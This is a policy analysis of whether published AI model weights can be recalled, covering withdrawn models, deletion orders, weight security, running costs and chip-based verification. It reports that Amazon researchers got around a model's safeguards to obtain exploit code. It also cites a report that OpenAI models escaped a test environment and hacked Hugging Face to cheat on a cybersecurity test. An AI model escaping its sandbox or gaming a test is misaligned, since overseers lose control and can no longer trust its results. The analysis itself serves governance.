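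A more radical option is to build the weights into the chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of Taalas, whose chips permanently encode one model in their transistors. Each chip is a physical copy that an inspector could count, like a warhead. But the manufacturer needs the weights as a file to design the chip. Counting the chips would count all the copies only if everyone could be sure that no one had kept the file, which brings back the problem of proving deletion.

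All these schemes have to begin before the weights get out, preferably before training starts. They could help states track a closed model, but they cannot restore control over a published one.

### Are weights more like a bomb design?

Several writers disagree with the comparison used so far, between weights and fissile material. They compare AI chips to uranium instead, which makes published weights look more like the design of a bomb.

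Governments have never been able to recall weapon designs once they leaked. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including Ord's account of how Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Even with what the spies had learned, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and reprocessing plants to make plutonium, and it did not test a bomb until August 1949. Governments later slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling and inspecting fissile material, without getting the designs back.

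If weights resemble a design, failing to count them is less alarming, because governments could concentrate on hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry and colleagues, compares chips and data centres with uranium and enrichment plants. Both require large investments, have peaceful and dangerous uses, and come in measurable grades. Engineers can rate chips by operations per watt and uranium by enrichment level. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips the way governments treat enriched uranium, since officials can track physical objects and stop smugglers from moving them.

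The analogy also restores a ceiling. Chips don't copy themselves, so inspectors can compare the number that factories produced with the number they can locate. The missing chips limit how many copies of a model could run in secret at any one time:

copies running at once ≤ hidden chips ÷ chips needed per copy

Harack and colleagues apply similar reasoning to computing power. The more of it inspectors can match to permitted activities, the less remains for prohibited ones. As with plutonium, secret production would make the count unreliable, though a country that invests heavily in its known chip plants has less money and expertise left for hidden ones.

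The main weakness of the design analogy is that it understates how much work the developer has already done for whoever downloads the weights. A country that steals a bomb design still faces the most expensive part of the project, while someone who downloads a model has avoided it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics chips to train but only a few to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3, which is more than a few but less than one percent of the lower training figure. According to Harack and colleagues, someone can modify an open model and run it on a small scale for thousands of dollars, compared with the hundreds of millions needed to create it.

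*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training a model to enriching uranium, because each depends on an input that is hard to produce and that governments might be able to regulate. In this analogy, the weights are like the enriched uranium, and a developer that publishes them gives away the product of the hardest step. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a limit to their own comparison, because releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls that rely on hardware.

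Chips are also harder to control than uranium. They give off no telltale radiation, and millions of people have legitimate uses for them. Smugglers moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to US Justice Department figures that Gomes cites. Chips can also be reused, whereas a bomb destroys its plutonium. The number of hidden chips therefore limits how much a model can do at once, but not how much it can do over several years.

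The ceiling on chips also becomes less useful over time. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends largely on physics and changes slowly. Barnett cites estimates that improved methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the computing power needed to run such a model also falls, a hidden stock of chips that is harmless today could become dangerous without anyone adding to it.

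Weights resemble a weapon design more closely when a model's ability depends less on training and more on the computing power its user supplies. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which developers stop increasing the computing power they use for training but use a hundred times as much to run each model. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay to run the model, which would be most of the total cost at the scale of today's leading services. This would make weights much more like a weapon design and hardware much more like plutonium.

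Kimi K3 has already moved some way in this direction. It always reasons before it answers, and Moonshot obtained its published test scores at the highest reasoning setting. Somebody with the weights but few chips could run it only slowly or on fewer tasks. But the file already contains the results of the training that made this reasoning possible, so the design analogy fits Kimi K3 only in part. Governments could restrict what people do with a model they can never recall, but the restrictions would have to work against people who need far fewer chips than the developer did.

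## What happened when published, leaked or hosted models were withdrawn

Since 2023, companies have tried several times to withdraw a model that outsiders could already download, and in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic switch off two models it hosted. These cases are only a rough test of the premise that nobody can recall published weights, because none of the companies seriously tried to get back every copy and nobody counted the copies before and after.

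| Model | Who withdrew it | How long it had been out | What outsiders could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Meta, by copyright notice, March 2023 | 17 days after the leak | The weights, by torrent |
| WizardLM-2 | Microsoft, April 2024 | A few hours | Re-uploaded weights and a hosted version |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Runway, August 2024 | 22 months | Identical copies on the same site |
| VibeVoice-Large | Microsoft, September 2025 | 9 days | Backups of the weights and code |
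| Claude Fable 5 (hosted) | Anthropic, on government orders, June 2026 | 3 days | Nothing |

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, somebody posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through various torrents, and one user proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

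On 20 March, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), asking it to remove llama-dl, a project that held a script for downloading the weights. Other users had made linked copies of the project, and Meta's agent stated that all or most of them infringed too, so GitHub acted against the whole network of 403 projects. The notice did not affect the torrents.

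Eleven days later, somebody contested the removal. The *DMCA Counter Notification via Email* (2023), posted on GitHub, argued that nobody could hold a copyright in LLaMA, partly because Meta had trained it on publicly available data. Under US law, a host that receives a counter-notice normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. If a court accepted the argument, developers would lose their quickest legal way to get leaked weights off websites.

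In June, two US senators complained to Meta's chief executive that the leak had made the model available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), an announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

Meta's legal position probably affected businesses more than hobbyists. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research, so a company that built a product on the leaked files risked a lawsuit. That spring, other researchers began training OpenLLaMA, a reproduction with a permissive licence, even though anyone could download the original by torrent. Their effort suggests that legal permission still mattered.

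### Releases that developers took back

Microsoft published the language model WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because its researchers had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Several people who had already downloaded the model put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media concluded that nobody could now effectively remove it from the internet.

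OctoAI, a company that hosted models for paying customers, had put WizardLM-2 on its servers almost as soon as it was released, and kept offering it after Microsoft withdrew it. WizardLM-2 was also a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, which Mistral had already published, so even a complete recall would presumably have left most of the model's abilities available to the public.

Microsoft withdrew a second model in 2025, this time because of misuse. VibeVoice generates up to 90 minutes of realistic speech at a time. Microsoft wrote on its *VibeVoice* (2025) page that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways that didn't fit its stated purpose. In an earlier version of the note, Microsoft said the page would stay disabled until it was "confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", but it had no way to ensure this for copies already downloaded.

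An outsider had saved the code and weights about two days before the deletion. On the day Microsoft acted, that person announced the backup, which is now a package called *VibeVoice* (2025) on PyPI, a public software library. Two days later, the same page listed unofficial code for fine-tuning the model as forthcoming. Microsoft left the weights of a smaller version of VibeVoice online, so it seems to have wanted to make misuse less convenient and distance itself from that misuse, rather than recall the model.

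The training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, included hundreds of items of child sexual abuse material, and offenders used the model to make more. It was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over six million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Its writers had been asking the companies involved why the model was still available.

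The model disappeared from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024 because the AI company Runway had deleted its own page. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. Runway called the deletion a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. IEEE Spectrum found the model still available on Civitai, a rival site, along with hundreds of derivatives. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

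Copies also remained on Hugging Face. *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* (2024) dates from the day Runway deleted the original, and its owner duplicated it from another user's copy. A second page, the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, is labelled as a mirror of Runway's. A third, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, links to a file with the same digital fingerprint as Runway's original.

A hosting site can easily detect an exact fingerprint match, so Hugging Face could have blocked at least the unaltered copies. The case is therefore stronger evidence about what happens when a publisher deletes its own page than about what a hosting site could do if the law required it to remove a model.

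All these withdrawals made the models less convenient to get, because old links and programs that fetched the files from the original address stopped working. This probably deterred some casual users, though nobody measured how many. None of the withdrawals removed the capability, because anyone who knew a model's name could still find it by searching.

Whether people could legally keep using a withdrawn model depended on its licence. People who used the leaked LLaMA had never had Meta's permission, so Meta could still sue them. Microsoft had published VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files. The maintainers of *vibevoice-models*, a mirror on Hugging Face, say the licence still applies to the weights that Microsoft released. If they are right, the copies remained lawful after Microsoft withdrew the model.

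### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled them for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

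The order did not require a complete shutdown, but Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by cutting off Americans too, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe the order in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* as the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one.

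The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often than before.

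The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, and the US commerce secretary publicly confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order would have come three days later, too late to stop people from saving copies. People needed only a few hours to save copies of WizardLM-2, though it was a much smaller model. The new classifier would have protected only the hosted version.

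It is much less clear that the shutdown made anyone safer. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's open-weight K2 family, which no order to Anthropic could affect. Anthropic had an interest in this finding because it wanted the controls lifted. But if the finding is right, the particular ability that worried the government remained available in other models after the shutdown.

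The shutdown also gave customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off. Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. Only paying subscribers could use it at first, and Z.AI could have withdrawn it until 16 June, when it published the weights as a 1.51-terabyte download. That date comes from Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026) and from NVIDIA (2026), which also offers the model. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the launch the market's reply, but mistakenly say that Z.AI released the model for download on 13 June.

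Z.AI must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, so the shutdown influenced at most when and how the company announced it. The Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that if access to American models can end overnight, foreign governments and businesses will sensibly turn to open-weight ones, most of them Chinese.

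They point out that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have come before the shutdown, so it isn't evidence of how customers reacted. Still, recalling hosted models has a real drawback, because each time a government does it, some users may move to models it cannot recall.

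### When a regulator orders deletion

Anthropic kept the weights of Fable and Mythos throughout the shutdown, so it could restore the models quickly. A government that wanted the weights destroyed would have to order their holder to delete them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has issued such orders to companies that built models from data they had obtained or used improperly.

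In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it developed with its users' pictures, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data its app had illegally collected from children. In a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition images and any models built with them, and to tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same.

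The FTC cannot prove that a company has deleted every copy, but it can deter cheating. It knows the company's name and address. A false statement can lead to prosecution, a breach of the order can lead to heavy fines, and any employee who knows about a hidden copy can report it. The orders are also meant to stop a company from profiting from data it shouldn't have used. They can do this without eliminating every copy, because a model loses most of its commercial value when the company cannot openly sell or use it.

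None of this pressure works on people the regulator cannot identify. Rite Aid could pass on the instruction because it knew which companies had its images, but Meta had no list of who held LLaMA once the torrents were running. If the FTC ordered the developer of a published model to delete it, the developer could obey in full and everyone else would still have their copies. A foreign holder could ignore an order to delete its copy even if the FTC knew who it was.

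### Stolen weights and how to protect them

The people who spread LLaMA wanted others to have it, but a thief has reason to keep a stolen model secret, so there may be only one holder to deal with. Police might recover the files from a criminal whose servers they can seize, but they are unlikely to recover them from a foreign state, which can store the weights on a disconnected computer and ignore any court. Having few copies to recover helps only someone who knows about the theft and has power over the thief.

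The known cases are public leaks. In a 2024 study, the American research organisation RAND counted one case in which somebody had "irreversibly leaked" one of the best models of its time, and arguably a second. The first was LLaMA, and the second was a Mistral model that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access and did not demand that the uploader remove the model.

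RAND examined what it would take to prevent the theft of model weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at AI companies. It focused on weights because they contain the results of everything that went into training, including computing that reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves who have the weights need only the hardware to run the model and a description of its structure, which they might be able to infer from the weights.

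Weights are also easier to guard than an AI company's other secrets. An engineer can memorise a model's design but not terabytes of numbers. Most employees who work with a model need only its answers, so a company can give them an interface that runs the model without letting them copy it. RAND also expects the size of frontier models to make theft easier to notice or prevent. If a company limited its outgoing connection to one megabit per second, a thief would need 144 days to send out a model the size of Kimi K3, instead of a few hours at a gigabit.

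RAND sorts attackers into five groups, from amateurs to the most capable states, and sets out five matching levels of security. Its recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet achieve the highest level, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Adequate protection would require much more investment than companies were on course to make.

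Companies train these models to sell access to them, which is the main obstacle to keeping the weights secure. A developer could lock the weights in an isolated building with almost no outgoing connection, but it could not serve hundreds of millions of customers that way. Every hosted model therefore runs on machines that constantly send data to the outside world, and the developer has to make sure that this data never includes the weights.

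## What it takes to run a copy

A model's weights do nothing until a computer runs them, so the next premise in the argument is that people with copies can run them. Small models are easy to run. The largest ones need equipment that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, although people can rent it by the hour or use cheaper hardware that answers much more slowly.

### Fitting the weights into memory

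A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the computer has to read billions of weights, so it needs very fast memory. AI data centres use accelerators, which are chips designed for the arithmetic that models require and have their own fast memory. Two common Nvidia accelerators, the H100 and the H200, have 80 and 141 gigabytes of it, respectively.

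The weights take up this much memory, in bytes:

memory = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, which requires the memory of ten H200 GPUs or eighteen H100s. The published files are 1.56 terabytes and would need twelve H200s or twenty H100s.

These figures don't include the memory used while the model runs. The computer also has to store intermediate results for every token in the conversation, and Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens. Yotta Labs (2026), a computing provider, estimates that running the model takes about two terabytes of memory or more, spread over several machines. That would require at least fifteen H200s, or two full servers at the usual eight per server. One newer server may be enough, since Moonshot AI's page for the model on Dell's hub lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 accelerators as compatible,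 and eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes in total.

Kimi K3's design reduces the arithmetic needed to run it, but not the memory. Most of its weights belong to groups called experts, and each layer uses only 16 of its 896 specialised experts for a given token. The computer therefore uses about 104 billion weights per token, less than 4 percent of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory it can read quickly.

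Someone without accelerators could run the model from slower hardware. At 4 bits each, 104 billion weights take up 52 gigabytes. A drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would need about five seconds to fetch them for one token, and more than 14 hours for an answer of 10,000 tokens. A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory might read 500 gigabytes a second, which would allow at most about ten tokens a second. These speeds may be enough for a patient person with a few questions, but not for someone who wants the model to search thousands of files for security flaws.

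### Buying or renting the machine

*Our latest work*, the publications page of the AI research group Epoch AI, puts the price of AI chips in November 2026 at tens of thousands of dollars each. At an assumed $30,000 each, the sixteen H200s in two full servers would cost $480,000, not including other equipment, electricity and cooling. Renting is far cheaper for a short job. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, sixteen would cost $64 an hour, about $1,500 a day or $47,000 a month.

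Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for companies that serve many customers. It has not published the minimum needed to run the model, according to Northflank, a cloud company that helps customers run it. At the same assumed prices, 64 accelerators would cost $1.9 million to buy or about $6,100 a day to rent, but a small group working for itself wouldn't need that many.

How long the machine must be rented depends on how many tokens the work takes. In one test on Nvidia's GB300 chips, Kimi K3 produced 118 tokens a second for each user. At that speed, a single session would take nearly ten days to produce 100 million tokens. Running many sessions at once would finish the job sooner. The sessions can share one set of weights and each needs only its own working memory, so the tenth adds much less to the cost than the first. This favours companies with a steady stream of customers over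 a lone user whose expensive machine sits idle between questions.

Harder tasks tend to use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high reasoning setting on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test. The paper also finds that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models became larger and reasoned for longer. A person who can afford only brief answers from Kimi K3 therefore gets less ability from the same weights.

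Running a large model also takes skill. The operator has to split it across accelerators, connect them with fast links and decide how much memory to reserve for long conversations. Small mistakes can matter. For example, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to refer back to its earlier reasoning, so the operator's software has to return that reasoning to the model at every turn, along with the visible answers. Free programs and published instructions cover much of this work, and companies such as Northflank sell help with the rest, so a lack of expertise is less of a delay for people who can pay.

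### Making the same weights cheaper to run

One way users can reduce the cost of running a model is to round its weights so that each takes fewer bits. A model of Kimi K3's size would need forty H200s just to hold it at 16 bits per weight, compared with ten at 4 bits. K3's files already use 4-bit weights, which Moonshot prepared the model for during the later stages of training, so converting them to another 4-bit format would save almost nothing. Rounding to 2 bits would reduce the minimum to five H200s or nine H100s, but would probably make the model less accurate.

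Better software can make the same weights run faster. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, so the computer reads the large model's weights once for several tokens instead of once for each. In the GB300 test, this raised Kimi K3's speed from 118 to 370 tokens a second per user, which would cut the ten-day job to about three days. The small model is also public, so anyone who has the weights can use it.

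Newer chips also lower the cost. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the 2016 P100 after inflation but does arithmetic roughly 200 times as fast, making it about 37 times more cost-effective. Over nine years, that is an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year. Memory per dollar may have grown at a different rate.

### Replacing them with a smaller model

Developers can reduce the cost much further by training a smaller model. A model with 30 billion weights needs only 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and leaves space for the conversation. Such a model can be made more capable by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's answers. Those answers can come from a published large model, so its release may help people without data centres even if they never run it.

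In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The estimate uses several measures, including tests of knowledge and reasoning and a ranking based on people's preferences. A small model that does well on these tests may still be worse than a large one at long software projects. But for many uses, a person with a gaming computer can get roughly last year's best performance from an easily downloaded file.

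Smaller models also let the same hardware run more agents at once. In an October 2026 report listed in *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models simultaneously. With efficient open models, it could run billions.

If hardware improves, every existing copy of a released model becomes cheaper to run. If a developer instead trains a better small model, the old copies cost as much to run as before. To benefit, people have to download the new model, and its developer decides separately whether to publish it.

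### The thirteenfold fall in cost

Epoch AI's most widely quoted estimate doesn't separate these two effects. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and at each date looked for the cheapest way to reach a certain score with any model available.

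At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $8 after one year and $0.60 after two:

$100 ÷ 13 ≈ $8

$100 ÷ 13² ≈ $0.60

The rate varied by task, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. It also fell over time, from 75-fold a year when models first reached a given score to 4.7-fold two years later. At that slower rate, $100 of work would cost about $21 a year later, instead of $8. Costs also fall unevenly. On FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, they barely changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

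Most of the thirteenfold fall may come from newer models. In Roodman and Bye's main example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a science test for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. The cost fell more than 700-fold because OpenAI released a different model, so someone who had stolen o3's weights would not have gotten that saving.

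*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures more directly how the price of the same model changes. It tracks models from January 2025 to July 2026, using 21,024 prices posted by companies that sell access to them. An individual model's price fell by only about 7 percent a year. After adjusting for quality, prices fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. All of that decline came from the rising capability of the models on sale, whose average price rose slightly.

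The table applies each rate to work that costs $100 at the start.

| What stays the same | Estimate | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, using the cheapest model | Roodman and Bye | $8 | $0.60 |
| Benchmark score, using cost-efficient models | Gundlach and colleagues | $10–20 | $1–4 |
| Measured capability, average price per token | Zhu | $60 | $36 |
| The model itself, price per token | Zhu | $93 | $87 |

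The rows measure slightly different things. Zhu's figures are prices per token, so they don't reflect changes in how many tokens a task takes. They also cover a shorter and later period. Zhu tried to measure the cost of completed tasks, but the results were too uncertain to show a decline, and the data covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch AI's estimate.

Posted prices can also differ from the cost of running a model. A company may keep its prices the same when its costs fall, while someone running a private copy would benefit from cheaper hardware immediately. The 7 percent figure is therefore probably too low for private copies. If their running costs fall in proportion to gains in chip performance, $100 of work would cost about $67 after one year and $45 after two, with occasional larger savings from software. Those costs are still far above $8 and $0.60.

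Gundlach and colleagues estimated that technical improvements other than hardware reduced costs about 3-fold a year. To get this estimate, they looked only at open-weight models and removed the effect of cheaper chips. Many companies can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. The researchers count better training data and distillation among the technical improvements, but these produce new models, so only part of the 3-fold gain would help someone who keeps using the old weights.

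### Who can afford to misuse a large model

Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced actors to misuse the largest open models, because serving and fine-tuning them takes computing power and expertise. Z.AI, which worked on the framework, has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The costs support it for anyone who wants to own the hardware or run the model continuously. Half a million dollars is beyond most individuals, though within reach of a medium-sized company, a successful criminal group or any government.

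The argument is weaker for short jobs. At the assumed rental price, a weekend with sixteen accelerators would cost about $3,000. An individual could afford that, but would need a rental company to accept them as a customer and not object to the work. Expertise is also a weaker barrier than it seems, because only one person has to do the hardest part, which is fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes. Tse and colleagues note that this person can then distribute the altered version. Other people need enough hardware to run it, but not the skill or computing power to make it.

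Hardware costs could keep people from running Kimi K3 itself for much longer than they keep people from running a model with similar abilities. Hardware would have to become 96 times more cost-effective to bring the price of the $480,000 set of accelerators down to $5,000. That would take about eleven years if cost-effectiveness improved 1.5-fold a year, and more than four years if it improved 3-fold. But if small models continue to trail the frontier by a year or less, one that matches Kimi K3 on many standard tests could run on a consumer graphics card by about the middle of 2027. Cost would probably remain a barrier for longer on long programming projects and other work that small models do less well.

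## Limits that could still be checked after weights are public

Governments can inspect the equipment needed to run a large model. Nobody can list everyone who has a copy of Kimi K3, but a company that runs it for thousands of users needs hundreds of chips, a building and a large supply of electricity. Without getting the files back, governments could watch for use on that scale, act against the companies that host the model, or leave existing copies alone and restrict the training of new models.

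### Finding heavy use

To find heavy use of a published model, inspectors would look for chips instead of weight files. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a register of AI chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if built with current methods.

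Their draft treaty would cover every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to move these clusters to declared sites and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. They would also oversee the destruction of old ones, so no government could claim to have scrapped chips it had hidden.

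Governments would search for undeclared clusters with sales records, power data, interviews with people who build data centres, and informers. How much use could escape them depends on how much work a hidden cluster can do:

tokens per second ≈ chips × operations per chip per second × share of peak speed ÷ (2 × weights used per token)

An H100 chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights per token. Assuming each chip runs at 10 percent of its peak speed, it would produce about 480 tokens a second, enough for nearly five sessions at 100 tokens a second each. The table combines this estimate with Scher and colleagues' view of which clusters governments could find.

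| Cluster size, in H100s or equivalent | How hard it is to find | Kimi K3 sessions at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 480,000 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 48,000 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 4,800 |
| Just under 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 480 |
| 16 | Owner need not declare it | 76 |

A company serving the public would therefore struggle to hide, but a group running a few hundred AI agents might manage it. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger.

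The 16-chip limit would also do little to restrict private use of Kimi K3. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so the sixteen H200s that can hold the model count as exactly sixteen H100s, and their owner would not have to declare them. Scher and colleagues set the limit to stop large training runs, which depend mainly on arithmetic, while running a very large model depends more on memory. They suggest that governments might have to lower the limit to eight chips, but smaller clusters are harder to find.

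People who rent chips use declared data centres, but the register doesn't list customers, so the rental company would have to find out who each customer is and what the work is for. Each copy of Kimi K3 needs about sixteen H200s with fast links between them, so a customer can't hide a large job by renting single chips from many companies, but could still split the job by renting sixteen chips from each of ten companies.

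The US government has started to control rented computing. A licensing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But customers can work through another firm. The same article cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba. A rule about large amounts of computing would also not cover someone who rents sixteen chips for a weekend.

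### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to learn what its chips are doing. Training requires the chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so inspectors could require slow network cables that allow only inference. That would help enforce a ban on training new models, but it would not limit the use of a model that is already public, because running one is inference. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work.

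Harack and colleagues describe a way to check the work itself without exposing a company's or an army's secrets. While the chips run, special hardware turns the code, weights and data into short strings called cryptographic commitments. A string doesn't reveal the data, but it wouldn't match if the operator later produced different data. The operator then sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together. Computers there check whether the data match the strings and whether the work followed the agreed rules. The governments see only the result.

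Public weights would make part of this test easier because inspectors have their own copy of Kimi K3. The neutral data centre could compare a suspect model with that copy, even if somebody had slightly altered the suspect model.

Writing a rule that separates harmful uses from legitimate ones would be much harder. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted frontier models, but it had to send them real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish the victim from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. An inspector who saw only the text going into GLM-5.2 might also have mistaken Hugging Face for an attacker.

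Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They made fairly pessimistic assumptions, including rapid gains in efficiency and training spread over many small data centres, but also assumed that the major governments want a verification system and will let foreigners inspect their hardware.

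Verification devices that sit outside the AI chip, for example in network equipment, could be ready sooner. They might take only months of focused work to design, build and install, though Harack and colleagues say the difficulty and cost of using them at scale are still unclear. Some leading chips already have features for confidential computing, which lets parties run a calculation on private data and see only the result. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then produce enough chips with them to make up a meaningful share of the world's supply.

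Even a complete verification system for data centres would not cover private hardware. Harack and colleagues note that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Governments could regulate those cards or make manufacturers limit their AI performance. Exempting them would make an agreement much easier to carry out but would leave a significant share of AI work outside it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Verifying how models are used could therefore work for a large commercial service or a national programme, but not for a small model on somebody's own computer.

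### Chokepoints in 2026

Governments can act through companies without waiting for a verification system. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The weights are a poor chokepoint once people abroad have them. Gomes notes that a US rule of January 2025 controlled exports of certain closed weights but exempted published ones. The government withdrew the rule by May. Chips, data centres and hosting services are better chokepoints because many users depend on fairly few suppliers.

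After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Trump administration also considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A third option was to put Moonshot on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology.

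An Entity List designation would restrict what Americans can supply to Moonshot, so it might slow the company's next model, but it would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. Liability for hosts would affect current use more directly, because American hosting companies would probably stop offering the model.

The White House's public case against Moonshot was that it had secretly distilled American models, meaning it had trained its own models on their answers. If distillation is the main concern, the measures might succeed by costing Moonshot money, even if everyone kept using the weights. A government worried about cyberattacks would need the measures to stop dangerous use, which is much harder.

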